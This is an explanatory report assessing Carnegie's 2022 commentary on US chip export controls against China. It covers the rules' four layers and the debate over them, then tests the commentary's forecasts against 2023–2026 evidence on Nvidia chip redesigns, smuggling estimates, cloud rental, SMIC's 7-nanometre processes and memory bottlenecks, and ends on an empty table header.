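# "Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet": Carnegie's 2022 commentary on the US chip controls and how its forecasts held up

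## What did the commentary say the United States was betting on?

*Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, by Matt Sheehan, is a short commentary on the US export controls on China's chip industry. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published it on 27 October 2022, twenty days after the US Commerce Department announced the controls. Sheehan studies China's AI industry at Carnegie.

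The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, the machines that make advanced chips, and parts for those machines. They also limited what Americans could do for China's advanced chip factories. Sheehan argued that controls this broad would push China to build its own chip industry, and that the US government was betting it could damage that industry so deeply that the extra push would not matter. He did not predict that the bet would succeed, but he set out what it depended on and forecast its effects over the next ten years and beyond.

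### How the industry and the controls work

It usually takes several companies to produce an advanced chip. A company such as Nvidia, the American firm that dominates AI chips, designs the circuit. A factory called a fab, often owned by a different company, makes the chip. The fab buys its machines from toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, or Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States. Companies from those three countries supply 90 percent of the machines that advanced chips require, according to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). Martijn Rasser was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Kevin Wolf had run export controls at the Commerce Department.

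These firms improve through what Sheehan calls co-engineering, in which buyers and sellers give each other feedback and refine their products together. A fab gets better by working on demanding designs, and a toolmaker gets better by putting its machines into a good fab and learning where they fall short. A toolmaker whose only customers are weak fabs will therefore struggle to advance, however much money it has.

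US export controls work mostly through licences. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. The list alone doesn't stop a listed company from buying similar goods made elsewhere, so the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Every fab uses some American equipment, as Rasser and Wolf point out, so the rule can reach almost any chip in the world. Officials may still grant a licence, but under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, which in practice comes close to a ban.

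### The controls before October 2022

Sheehan describes more than four years in which Washington experimented with controls that reached deeper into the supply chain, starting with chips. The Commerce Department put ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List and later took it off. It then listed ZTE's larger rival Huawei, which kept buying advanced chips from fabs in Taiwan and South Korea. According to a later account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, the department concluded in May 2020 that the 2019 listing had failed to achieve its goals. The government responded by applying a version of the FDPR to Huawei, so that any company in the world that made chips with US technology needed a licence to sell to it.

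That hurt Huawei badly, but the damage could last only while China couldn't make such chips itself. The second layer of controls therefore covered chipmaking tools. In 2018 US officials had already persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell Chinese fabs its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML makes. Washington later put SMIC, China's leading fab company, on the Entity List. But the Trump administration still granted licences to supply both Huawei and SMIC for certain older consumer products, as Rasser and Wolf note.

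Evidence that the Chinese military could get round a list of named buyers unsettled this arrangement. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen gives the example of the National University of Defense Technology. After the Obama administration cut it off from Intel's high-end Xeon chips in 2015, the university kept building leading supercomputers with Xeon chips bought through shell companies. Some in Washington concluded that only a ban on sales to the whole country would work. Others replied that such a ban would make China independent of American technology sooner. Sheehan calls this dispute capabilities versus leverage, a choice between weakening China's technology now and keeping China dependent to preserve influence for later.

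### Four layers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. Sheehan reads them as four layers, with the first two widening existing controls and the last two adding new ones.

The first layer is chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two tests at once. It had to exchange data with other chips, leaving aside volatile memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to satisfy

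bit length × TOPS ≥ 4,800

where TOPS is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers sits exactly on the line, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Allen explains the data-rate test as a way to single out chips built for networking together in data centres, while leaving game consoles alone. A new version of the FDPR extended the requirement to chips made anywhere in the world. The Bureau also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and tightened the FDPR for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

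Chipmaking tools are the second layer, and here the Bureau used two methods. It listed particular machines, all of them for depositing thin films of material such as cobalt or tungsten on a wafer. It also required a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew that it would help develop or make chips at a fab in China that passed any of these thresholds:

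| What the fab makes | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Logic chips (processors) | Three-dimensional transistors, or a 16/14-nanometre process or finer |
| NAND memory (long-term storage) | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM memory (short-term working memory) | 18-nanometre half-pitch or finer |

The logic threshold covered chips that China was already making. SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel, and Allen at CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to put that production line out of business. The new policy aimed to push China backwards, whereas earlier policy had aimed to keep it a couple of generations behind. The Bureau would, however, judge each application on its merits for fabs in China whose owners came from the United States or a listed group of friendly countries.

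Sheehan notes that the ban on tools, unlike the ban on chips, did not apply worldwide. American toolmakers had to stop selling, but their Japanese and Dutch competitors could continue.

The third layer, components, targeted China's own toolmakers. Sheehan's examples are precision lasers and mirrors, which often come from a single firm in the United States or an allied country. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction that would be used to develop or produce chipmaking tools in China, including tools for older chips. It offered no case-by-case review for foreign-owned companies in this layer. But Rasser and Wolf observe that foreign-made items shipped from outside the United States remained unrestricted. A German laser, for example, might not have needed a licence, so the layer covered less than Sheehan describes.

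The last layer of the controls applied to people. "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the country, now needed a licence to ship items to China's advanced fabs, help others ship them, or service them there, even when the items fell outside US export law. Sheehan expected two kinds of damage. Many of the machines need maintenance every couple of days, so withdrawing American service staff would hurt at once. Chipmaking also depends on skill that engineers build up over decades and cannot write down in a manual, which is why Chinese firms had been paying so well for engineers from the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

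Sheehan overstated this layer of the law when he wrote that all of these groups "have been forced to halt work with Chinese semiconductor firms". The rules restricted particular acts, chiefly supplying and servicing, rather than all work by Americans for Chinese chip companies. They were aimed at fabs above the thresholds, but also covered some dealings with fabs whose output the American did not know. On 28 October, the day after the commentary appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) narrowed the interpretation further, limiting the restriction on work for these fabs to people who authorise deliveries, carry them out or service the equipment. It exempted clerical staff, as well as development and production work not directly connected to supplying or servicing specific items for advanced fabs. The Bureau's January 2023 update, *FAQs for Interim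 Final Rule* (2023), kept those limits and added Macau. The department later wrote the guidance into the rules, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*.

Sheehan could not have seen any of this when he wrote, and he was more accurate about how companies were behaving that month. Rasser and Wolf report that ASML and Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, pulled US persons off servicing and research work soon after the announcement. Still, the bet depends heavily on this layer, which was narrower than he believed. The layer also did not cover the many engineers at Tokyo Electron and other foreign toolmakers who held neither a US passport nor a green card.

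### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, Sheehan's account of the bet runs like this:

1. Designers, fabs and toolmakers advance by co-engineering with capable partners.
2. Before October 2022 the best Chinese designers could have their chips made in Taiwan, and Chinese fabs could buy foreign tools. Neither had much reason to work with weaker Chinese partners.
3. Access to foreign technology therefore kept China dependent, which gave the United States leverage.
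4. A broad ban on chips and tools takes the foreign partners away and forces Chinese firms to work with one another, as a self-sufficient industry would.
5. A block on components and skilled people makes that cooperation much less productive.
6. So the ban can weaken China now without giving it independence later, provided that the harm in step 5 outweighs the gain in step 4.

Steps 1 to 4 are the old case against a ban. Only step 5 is new, and the bet is the proviso in step 6. Sheehan gives a reason to take the bet seriously, which is that the handicaps compound. Chinese designers lose access to good fabs, Chinese fabs lose access to good tools, and Chinese toolmakers lose access to good components. He doesn't estimate how large either side of the balance is, and probably no one could have in October 2022.

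Step 2 was already weakening. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most advanced chipmakers, had more than 800 staff working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain, an effort that was two years old by May 2021. CSIS, drawing on *Nikkei Asia* reporting, adds that YMTC had formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. So at least one leading chipmaker was co-engineering with domestic suppliers well before the broad ban forced it to. This can support either side. Critics said controls would cause this shift, but if American leverage was shrinking anyway, Washington had less to lose by using it.

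Sheehan inferred the bet from the way the controls fit together. The Bureau justified the rules by citing Chinese weapons development, military planning and surveillance. On 2 November, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Thea Rozman Kendler said that they rested on security and foreign policy, "not economic considerations", as the law firm Pillsbury (2022) reported. No official spoke of a bet in either text. The inference still looks sound, because the Bureau states in the rule that China's ability to make such chips at home would be contrary to US interests.

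[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "The rule itself supports the inference, since the Bureau states in it that China's ability to make such chips at home would be contrary to US interests."]

### The debate in 2022

The argument over self-reliance had flared up a month earlier, when news broke on 1 September that the US government had told Nvidia and its rival AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Critics said Chinese chip designers had been unable to win customers from Nvidia, and without customers they could not afford to catch up. A ban, they argued, would give them those customers. Allen at CSIS agreed that a ban on chips alone would have made little sense, but he thought the October rules added what it lacked.

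Allen also counted four controls, which he called chokeholds, but his list differed slightly from Sheehan's. He listed chip design software separately, a market that three largely American-based companies dominate, and treated the limits on US persons as a supporting measure. He argued that a Chinese designer might keep using pirated American software but could no longer have the resulting high-end AI chip made abroad. He was more confident than Sheehan about components. He thought chipmaking equipment was the most durable American advantage, and that Chinese toolmakers would be starting from scratch without US components.

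The published warning that best explained how the controls could backfire came a year and a half before the rules. In *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, Fuller (2021) argued that the wider the sanctions, the more willing both Chinese and foreign firms would be to cooperate with China's efforts to escape them. Sanctions on Huawei alone left every other Chinese company free to prefer American suppliers, but sanctions on the whole country make American parts a liability for anyone who wants to sell there. Fuller also noted that China was very weak in fab equipment and design software, and that new chip subsidies in the West would bring toolmakers other customers, which might make some controls tolerable to US partners. Nine days before the October announcement, Kumar (2022) argued in *Chip bans on countries like China will hurt the U.S* that such bans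 would not work and would hurt the United States more than they helped. Sheehan counted himself among the analysts who had warned of the risks, and he still thought the concerns legitimate.

In December, Rasser and Wolf defended the timing of the decision. They argued that nobody can forecast another country's technology well enough to pick the ideal moment, especially when that country hides its progress. This answered a possible argument for waiting, which was that US leverage would grow because the computing power needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months. They added that researchers might find ways to train models with less computing power, and that Chinese firms could rent computing power abroad. But renting also weakens their own case, since it undermines the current ban as much as it would undermine future leverage.

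Rasser and Wolf were firmer on self-reliance, writing that China "cannot will its way to autarky". They said it had fallen well short of targets it set in 2015, corruption had plagued the industry, and money alone could not buy the missing skills and tools. They conceded more about the possibility that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products to escape US jurisdiction, which they called a realistic concern and a calculated risk. Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* also treats this as one of the open questions that will determine the long-term effect. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM International could build substitutes for the restricted American machines within months, so they approved of the controls on the condition that allies join in soon.

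### The forecasts

Sheehan gave rough periods for his forecasts but did not say how to test them. The dates below count from the commentary's publication, so the year from October 2025 to October 2026 falls in neither of his first two periods. The tests below are based on his wording.

1. Within one to three years, that is by October 2025, the controls would have a "truly devastating" impact on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. Stockpiles would run down and China would fall back on chips that the rest of the industry had left behind. Idle production lines at SMIC and YMTC, and Chinese AI developers reduced to much older chips, would bear him out. A steady supply of advanced chips by any route, legal or not, would count against him, as would volume production in China beyond the 2022 thresholds.

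2. Four to ten years out, from October 2026 to October 2032, the effects would remain deep, but China would probably begin to find other sources of tools and components. Sheehan suspected that these would come less from Chinese invention than from foreign firms removing US parts, as had happened, he thought, after earlier US controls on satellites. He cited industry estimates of four to six years to build an overseas fab free of US restrictions. These are separate claims. A China near the frontier well before 2032 would refute the first. The second fails if the new tools turn out to be mainly Chinese, and holds if foreign toolmakers sell China machines with the American content taken out.

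3. Allied governments would weigh the costs differently from Washington, because their economies depend more on China and they do not see themselves as fighting for global primacy. Their companies would at least try to answer only to their own governments. Sheehan gave no date. Late, narrow or reluctant allied controls would fit the forecast, and prompt adoption of the full US package would not.

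4. Over the longer run the effects were "deeply uncertain". Sheehan's phrase for the period is "in the next decade", which taken literally overlaps with the second forecast, though its place in the text suggests the years after. A forecast of uncertainty can hardly fail, but the possibility he described can be checked: Chinese designers, fabs and toolmakers, forced together, survive the first shock and emerge strong and free of US control. Competitive Chinese chips made on Chinese tools would point that way. Continued dependence on foreign machines and parts, or a long stall at older generations, would point the other way.

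## Did China lose access to advanced AI chips?

The controls limited the number of AI chips China could get more than their quality. Sheehan expected Chinese developers to be stuck with outdated chips by October 2025, but they kept getting modern ones. They bought versions that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the rules, rented computing power abroad and used smuggled chips. Even so, Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or perhaps 8 percent including smuggled chips.

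### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

The October 2022 rules restricted only chips that met both of their tests, so Nvidia could avoid them by lowering one score. Its main AI chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 for calculating power, just over the limit, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit. In November 2022 Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same calculating power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100.

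The slower connection did make large models slower to train. Developers train them on thousands of chips that must keep sharing results, and a slow link leaves some chips idle. But good software can reduce the delay, and the slower link doesn't affect a chip working alone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate test, so that computing power alone could trigger the licence requirement. It also began to measure computing power per square millimetre, which stopped companies from selling several small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia responded in 2024 with the H20, which scored 2,368 for computing power, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its size would have needed a licence. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

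| Chip | Calculating power (2022 limit: 4,800) | Data rate, GB per second (2022 limit: 600) | Legal sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | From November 2022 to the October 2023 tightening |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | From March 2023 to the October 2023 tightening |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | From 2024 to April 2025; US permission again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Under licence in 2026, until Nvidia stopped shipping |

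Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power. That April, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 too. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, and sales did not resume. So when Sheehan's first forecast period ended that October, Beijing was restricting imports of the best chip Nvidia could legally sell there.

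### How much computing power China had

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. Google alone owned roughly 25 percent. Epoch AI estimated how many leading AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, then divided them among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. It measured computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same work. The Chinese figure includes Huawei's chips, which by the end of 2025 supplied more of China's computing power than Nvidia's did, at least on paper. It excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

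The smuggling study covers part of that gap. Its researchers made two separate estimates of the same quantity:

- They added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false allegations and for cases that nobody had discovered, assuming as a middle value that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000.
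- They multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass those sellers. This gave a median of 700,000.

Combining the two gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Most of the allegations are also unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly compatible with its own.

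These numbers can be added to China's legal stock. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, the total is about 20 million and China's 5 percent is about 1 million. Adding 660,000 smuggled brings China to about 8 percent, with smuggling supplying two-fifths of it. Epoch AI's own figure for smuggling is lower, roughly a third of China's computing power, and the difference seems to be rounding. The smuggling study equates 300,000 H100-equivalents with a quarter of what China had imported legally or made at home, which implies about 1.2 million. A world total of about 22 million then fits all the published percentages:

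| Smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | China's share of world computing power | Smuggled part of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 7% | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | 8% | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 13% | 57% |

The two studies' figures are comparable enough for this purpose, since both use the same unit and run to the end of 2025. The world total is based on sales, so it should already include the smuggled chips, attributed to owners outside China. Reattributing them to China raises its share without changing the total.

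Smuggling mattered more than the legal trade in H20s. All the H20s that China imported before the ban were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, a third of the median estimate for smuggled chips. The smuggled chips were also better. Epoch AI thinks that H100s and H200s made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024, and that Blackwells made up about half in 2025. Blackwells are the generation after the H100, and the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell them to China. This is hard to reconcile with a forecast that China would fall back on chips the rest of the industry had left behind.

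### Which rules caused the shortage?

The 2022 chip restrictions did little to limit supply by themselves. For a year, they allowed Nvidia to sell China chips with the full computing power of its best models but slower connections between chips. If Washington had not changed the rules, Nvidia could presumably have done the same with each new generation, and Sheehan's forecast of devastation would have been entirely wrong about China's access to chips.

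The substantial cut came with the October 2023 revision, which lowered the score of the best chip China could buy without a licence from 15,832 to 2,368, a drop of 85 percent. The April 2025 restriction then blocked sales of the H20 as well. Smuggling grew as the legal supply shrank. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. It cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July 2025.

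It seems fair to judge Sheehan's forecast by the tightened rules as well, since he was forecasting the effects of a policy and officials were always likely to close its loopholes. His forecast then looks better, because the tightened rules did leave China short of advanced chips. But it is difficult to say how short. China's share of the world total fell partly because American companies spent enormous sums, which would have lowered it even without the controls. And from July 2025, some of the shortage was Beijing's choice.

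### The H200

In 2026 Washington loosened the rules further than most people would have expected in 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing export license applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming denial. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Its processing performance is more than three times the 2022 limit.

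The new policy, set out in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. It applies only to exports from the United States, and shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips have to pass through the United States first, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. Under the policy, Nvidia also can't send China more than half as many chips as it ships to American customers.

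Few chips reached China at first. By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received a delivery. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip. He pointed out that the department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

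In late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

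China's own limits on imports are probably part of the explanation. On 6 November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. That would be about half as much computing power as Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle was on the Chinese side. Several large internet companies did get about 10,000 chips each.

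However, the stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. The $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Nvidia reported for that quarter would cover fewer than 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the value used in Epoch AI's case list. Either the stockpile is much smaller than Reuters's sources believe, or most of it came from outside those sales. It would therefore be a mistake to add 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's total, even provisionally.

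### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also lawfully rent time on chips outside China that they were not allowed to buy. The October 2022 rules did not stop this because US export law applies to shipments of goods and transfers of software and technology, and a company that rents time on a server in Malaysia receives none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security took this view of cloud computing in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

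There is no good estimate of how much Chinese companies rent, but individual providers can be large. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, supplies Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of its chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. US and Singaporean authorities have investigated whether other chips that Megaspeed imported ended up in China.

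The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the loophole in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will decide each application on its merits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s, which is small for a training cluster, since DeepSeek used more than twice as many for the model described below. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

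The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It adds a licence requirement, except for American buyers, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that no one ever enforced.

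The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster confirm that it was published that day. The Associated Press had incorrectly reported on 16 November that it took effect immediately (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

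The Bureau still regulates chips rather than rental itself, and Wiley describes the change as narrowing the old exemption, not fully reversing it. The effect will depend on how many licences officials grant. The change was not in force during the period that Sheehan's first forecast covers.

### Did less computing power mean weaker AI?

The best-known evidence that China did not lose access to advanced AI chips comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2024 it released a model called V3, which it said it trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in under two months. It put the cost of that computing time at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding only four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public.

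DeepSeek's success mostly counts against the export controls as first written in 2022, because Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with them and could sell it legally until the 2023 revision. Many people nonetheless concluded that export controls in general had failed. The success also bears out Rasser and Wolf's warning that researchers might learn to train models with less computing power. Despite DeepSeek's efficiency, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

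American models have nonetheless stayed ahead. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. In December 2026 the best openly released models were Chinese, but they were still some months behind the strongest American ones.

A lag of months is small for a country with perhaps 8 percent of the world's computing power. Part of the reason may be that Chinese developers can learn from what American companies have already shown to work. Rented chips, which the 8 percent excludes, also help. But companies also need computing power to run experiments and serve customers, and a shortage there may not show up in a benchmark comparison of each country's best model. Chinese technology companies wanted more H200s than Beijing would let them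 import, which suggests that they felt short of computing power.

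## How did China respond, and can it now make its own advanced chips?

Chinese fabs did not fall back to older technology. SMIC has brought two more generations of 7-nanometre chips to market since the October 2022 rules, and by autumn 2026 its factories were running at almost full capacity. The controls have done more to limit how many AI chips China can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is now the tightest limit on its output.

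### What SMIC makes

SMIC made its first 7-nanometre chips around the middle of 2022, before the controls, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Ahmad and Wagner work at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that takes processors apart to see how they were made. In 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor made on SMIC's second 7-nanometre process, which is said to be a close copy of TSMC's, according to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

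A third version, called N+3, followed in Huawei's Mate 80 phones in late 2025. It is still well behind the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). Names like "7-nanometre" are now just labels, so transistor density is a better guide. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly denser than TSMC's N6 process at 108 million. But N6 is several generations old, and Nvidia's newest chips use a TSMC process with twice the density. The difference also means shorter battery life for phone users. Apple's low-power core does whole-number calculations 20 percent faster than the main core in Huawei's chip and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's.

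Chinese memory chips have also passed the 2022 thresholds. Some of the Huawei phones that Ahmad and Wagner opened contained DRAM that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had made on a process finer than the rules' 18-nanometre limit.

All this counts against the manufacturing half of Sheehan's first forecast, as does SMIC's lack of idle production lines. The company used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to *是时候重估中芯国际了* ("It's time to revalue SMIC"), a column by Eastland (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But most of that capacity makes older chips, so the figure is weak evidence about the advanced lines.

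Sheehan expected China to run into trouble as its stockpiles of chips and tools dwindled. But a fab can keep using its tools for as long as someone can maintain them, while a stockpile of chips runs out as data centres are built. SMIC developed its newer processes on equipment it had bought before 2022, plus some Chinese tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

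### Fine lines from older machines

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it relies on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which uses light of a longer wavelength. A DUV machine can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres in a single exposure, but the finest wiring in N+3 repeats every 32.5 nanometres.

A fab can get round this in two ways. It can split a dense pattern across several masks and expose them one after another, so that each set of lines falls in the gaps left by the last. Or it can print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, which halves the spacing, and repeating the process halves it again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC starts with lines 128 nanometres apart to form transistor parts 32 nanometres apart.

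Each extra step takes up machine time and adds another chance of a defect or a misaligned layer. Large chips suffer most. If defects land at random, the share of chips without one is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of AI chips measuring 800 square millimetres would. This probably explains why Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon, or dies, in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimetres each in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950. In Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

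Outside estimates of SMIC's yields are low. The bank Mizuho put the yield for Huawei's 910C at around 30 percent in 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Morgan Stanley gave the same figure for the older 910B and expected it to reach 70 percent by 2027, as Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* puts the yield for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, at only about 20 percent.

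Estimates of capacity disagree more. In February 2026 *Nikkei*'s sources said that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, apparently per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years (TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026)). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 45,000 a month for SMIC alone by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Actual output can fall well below capacity, which may explain part of the difference. Even the higher estimate for the end of 2025 is only about a tenth of SMIC's total capacity, which TrendForce's figures put at the equivalent of about 470,000 a month of the large wafers that advanced chips need. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen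 Chinese chip designers were competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity by July 2026.

Some of Huawei's AI chips used foreign-made parts. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. Huawei bought them through a shell company, and they would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, which use two dies each. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic and South Korean memory. It is therefore risky to treat Huawei's 2025 shipments as proof of what Chinese fabs can do.

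### Why memory is the bottleneck

An AI chip needs logic dies to do the arithmetic and memory beside them to supply the data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies connected to the logic by thousands of tiny wires. With slower memory, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Memory speed matters most when a trained model is generating an answer, because the chip has to read the model's data repeatedly.

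Washington restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks, mostly Samsung's, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. CXMT has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with this mix of memory:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
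| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of these chips would use Chinese HBM. Half would have no HBM, and Huawei intends that version for the stage of inference that depends least on memory speed. Epoch AI inferred the smuggling figures from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, and acknowledges that they are speculative.

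As with AI chips, the most damaging restriction came after the rules Sheehan was writing about. In 2022, Chinese designers could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) freely.

### More chips, less of the total

McGuire, who worked on these controls in government, wrote his study in December 2025 to argue against loosening them. He compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's and multiplied the power of each chip by the number the company might make. To be generous to Huawei, he included a case with twice the highest public estimates of its production, shown here next to Epoch AI's later estimate:

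| Year and source | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
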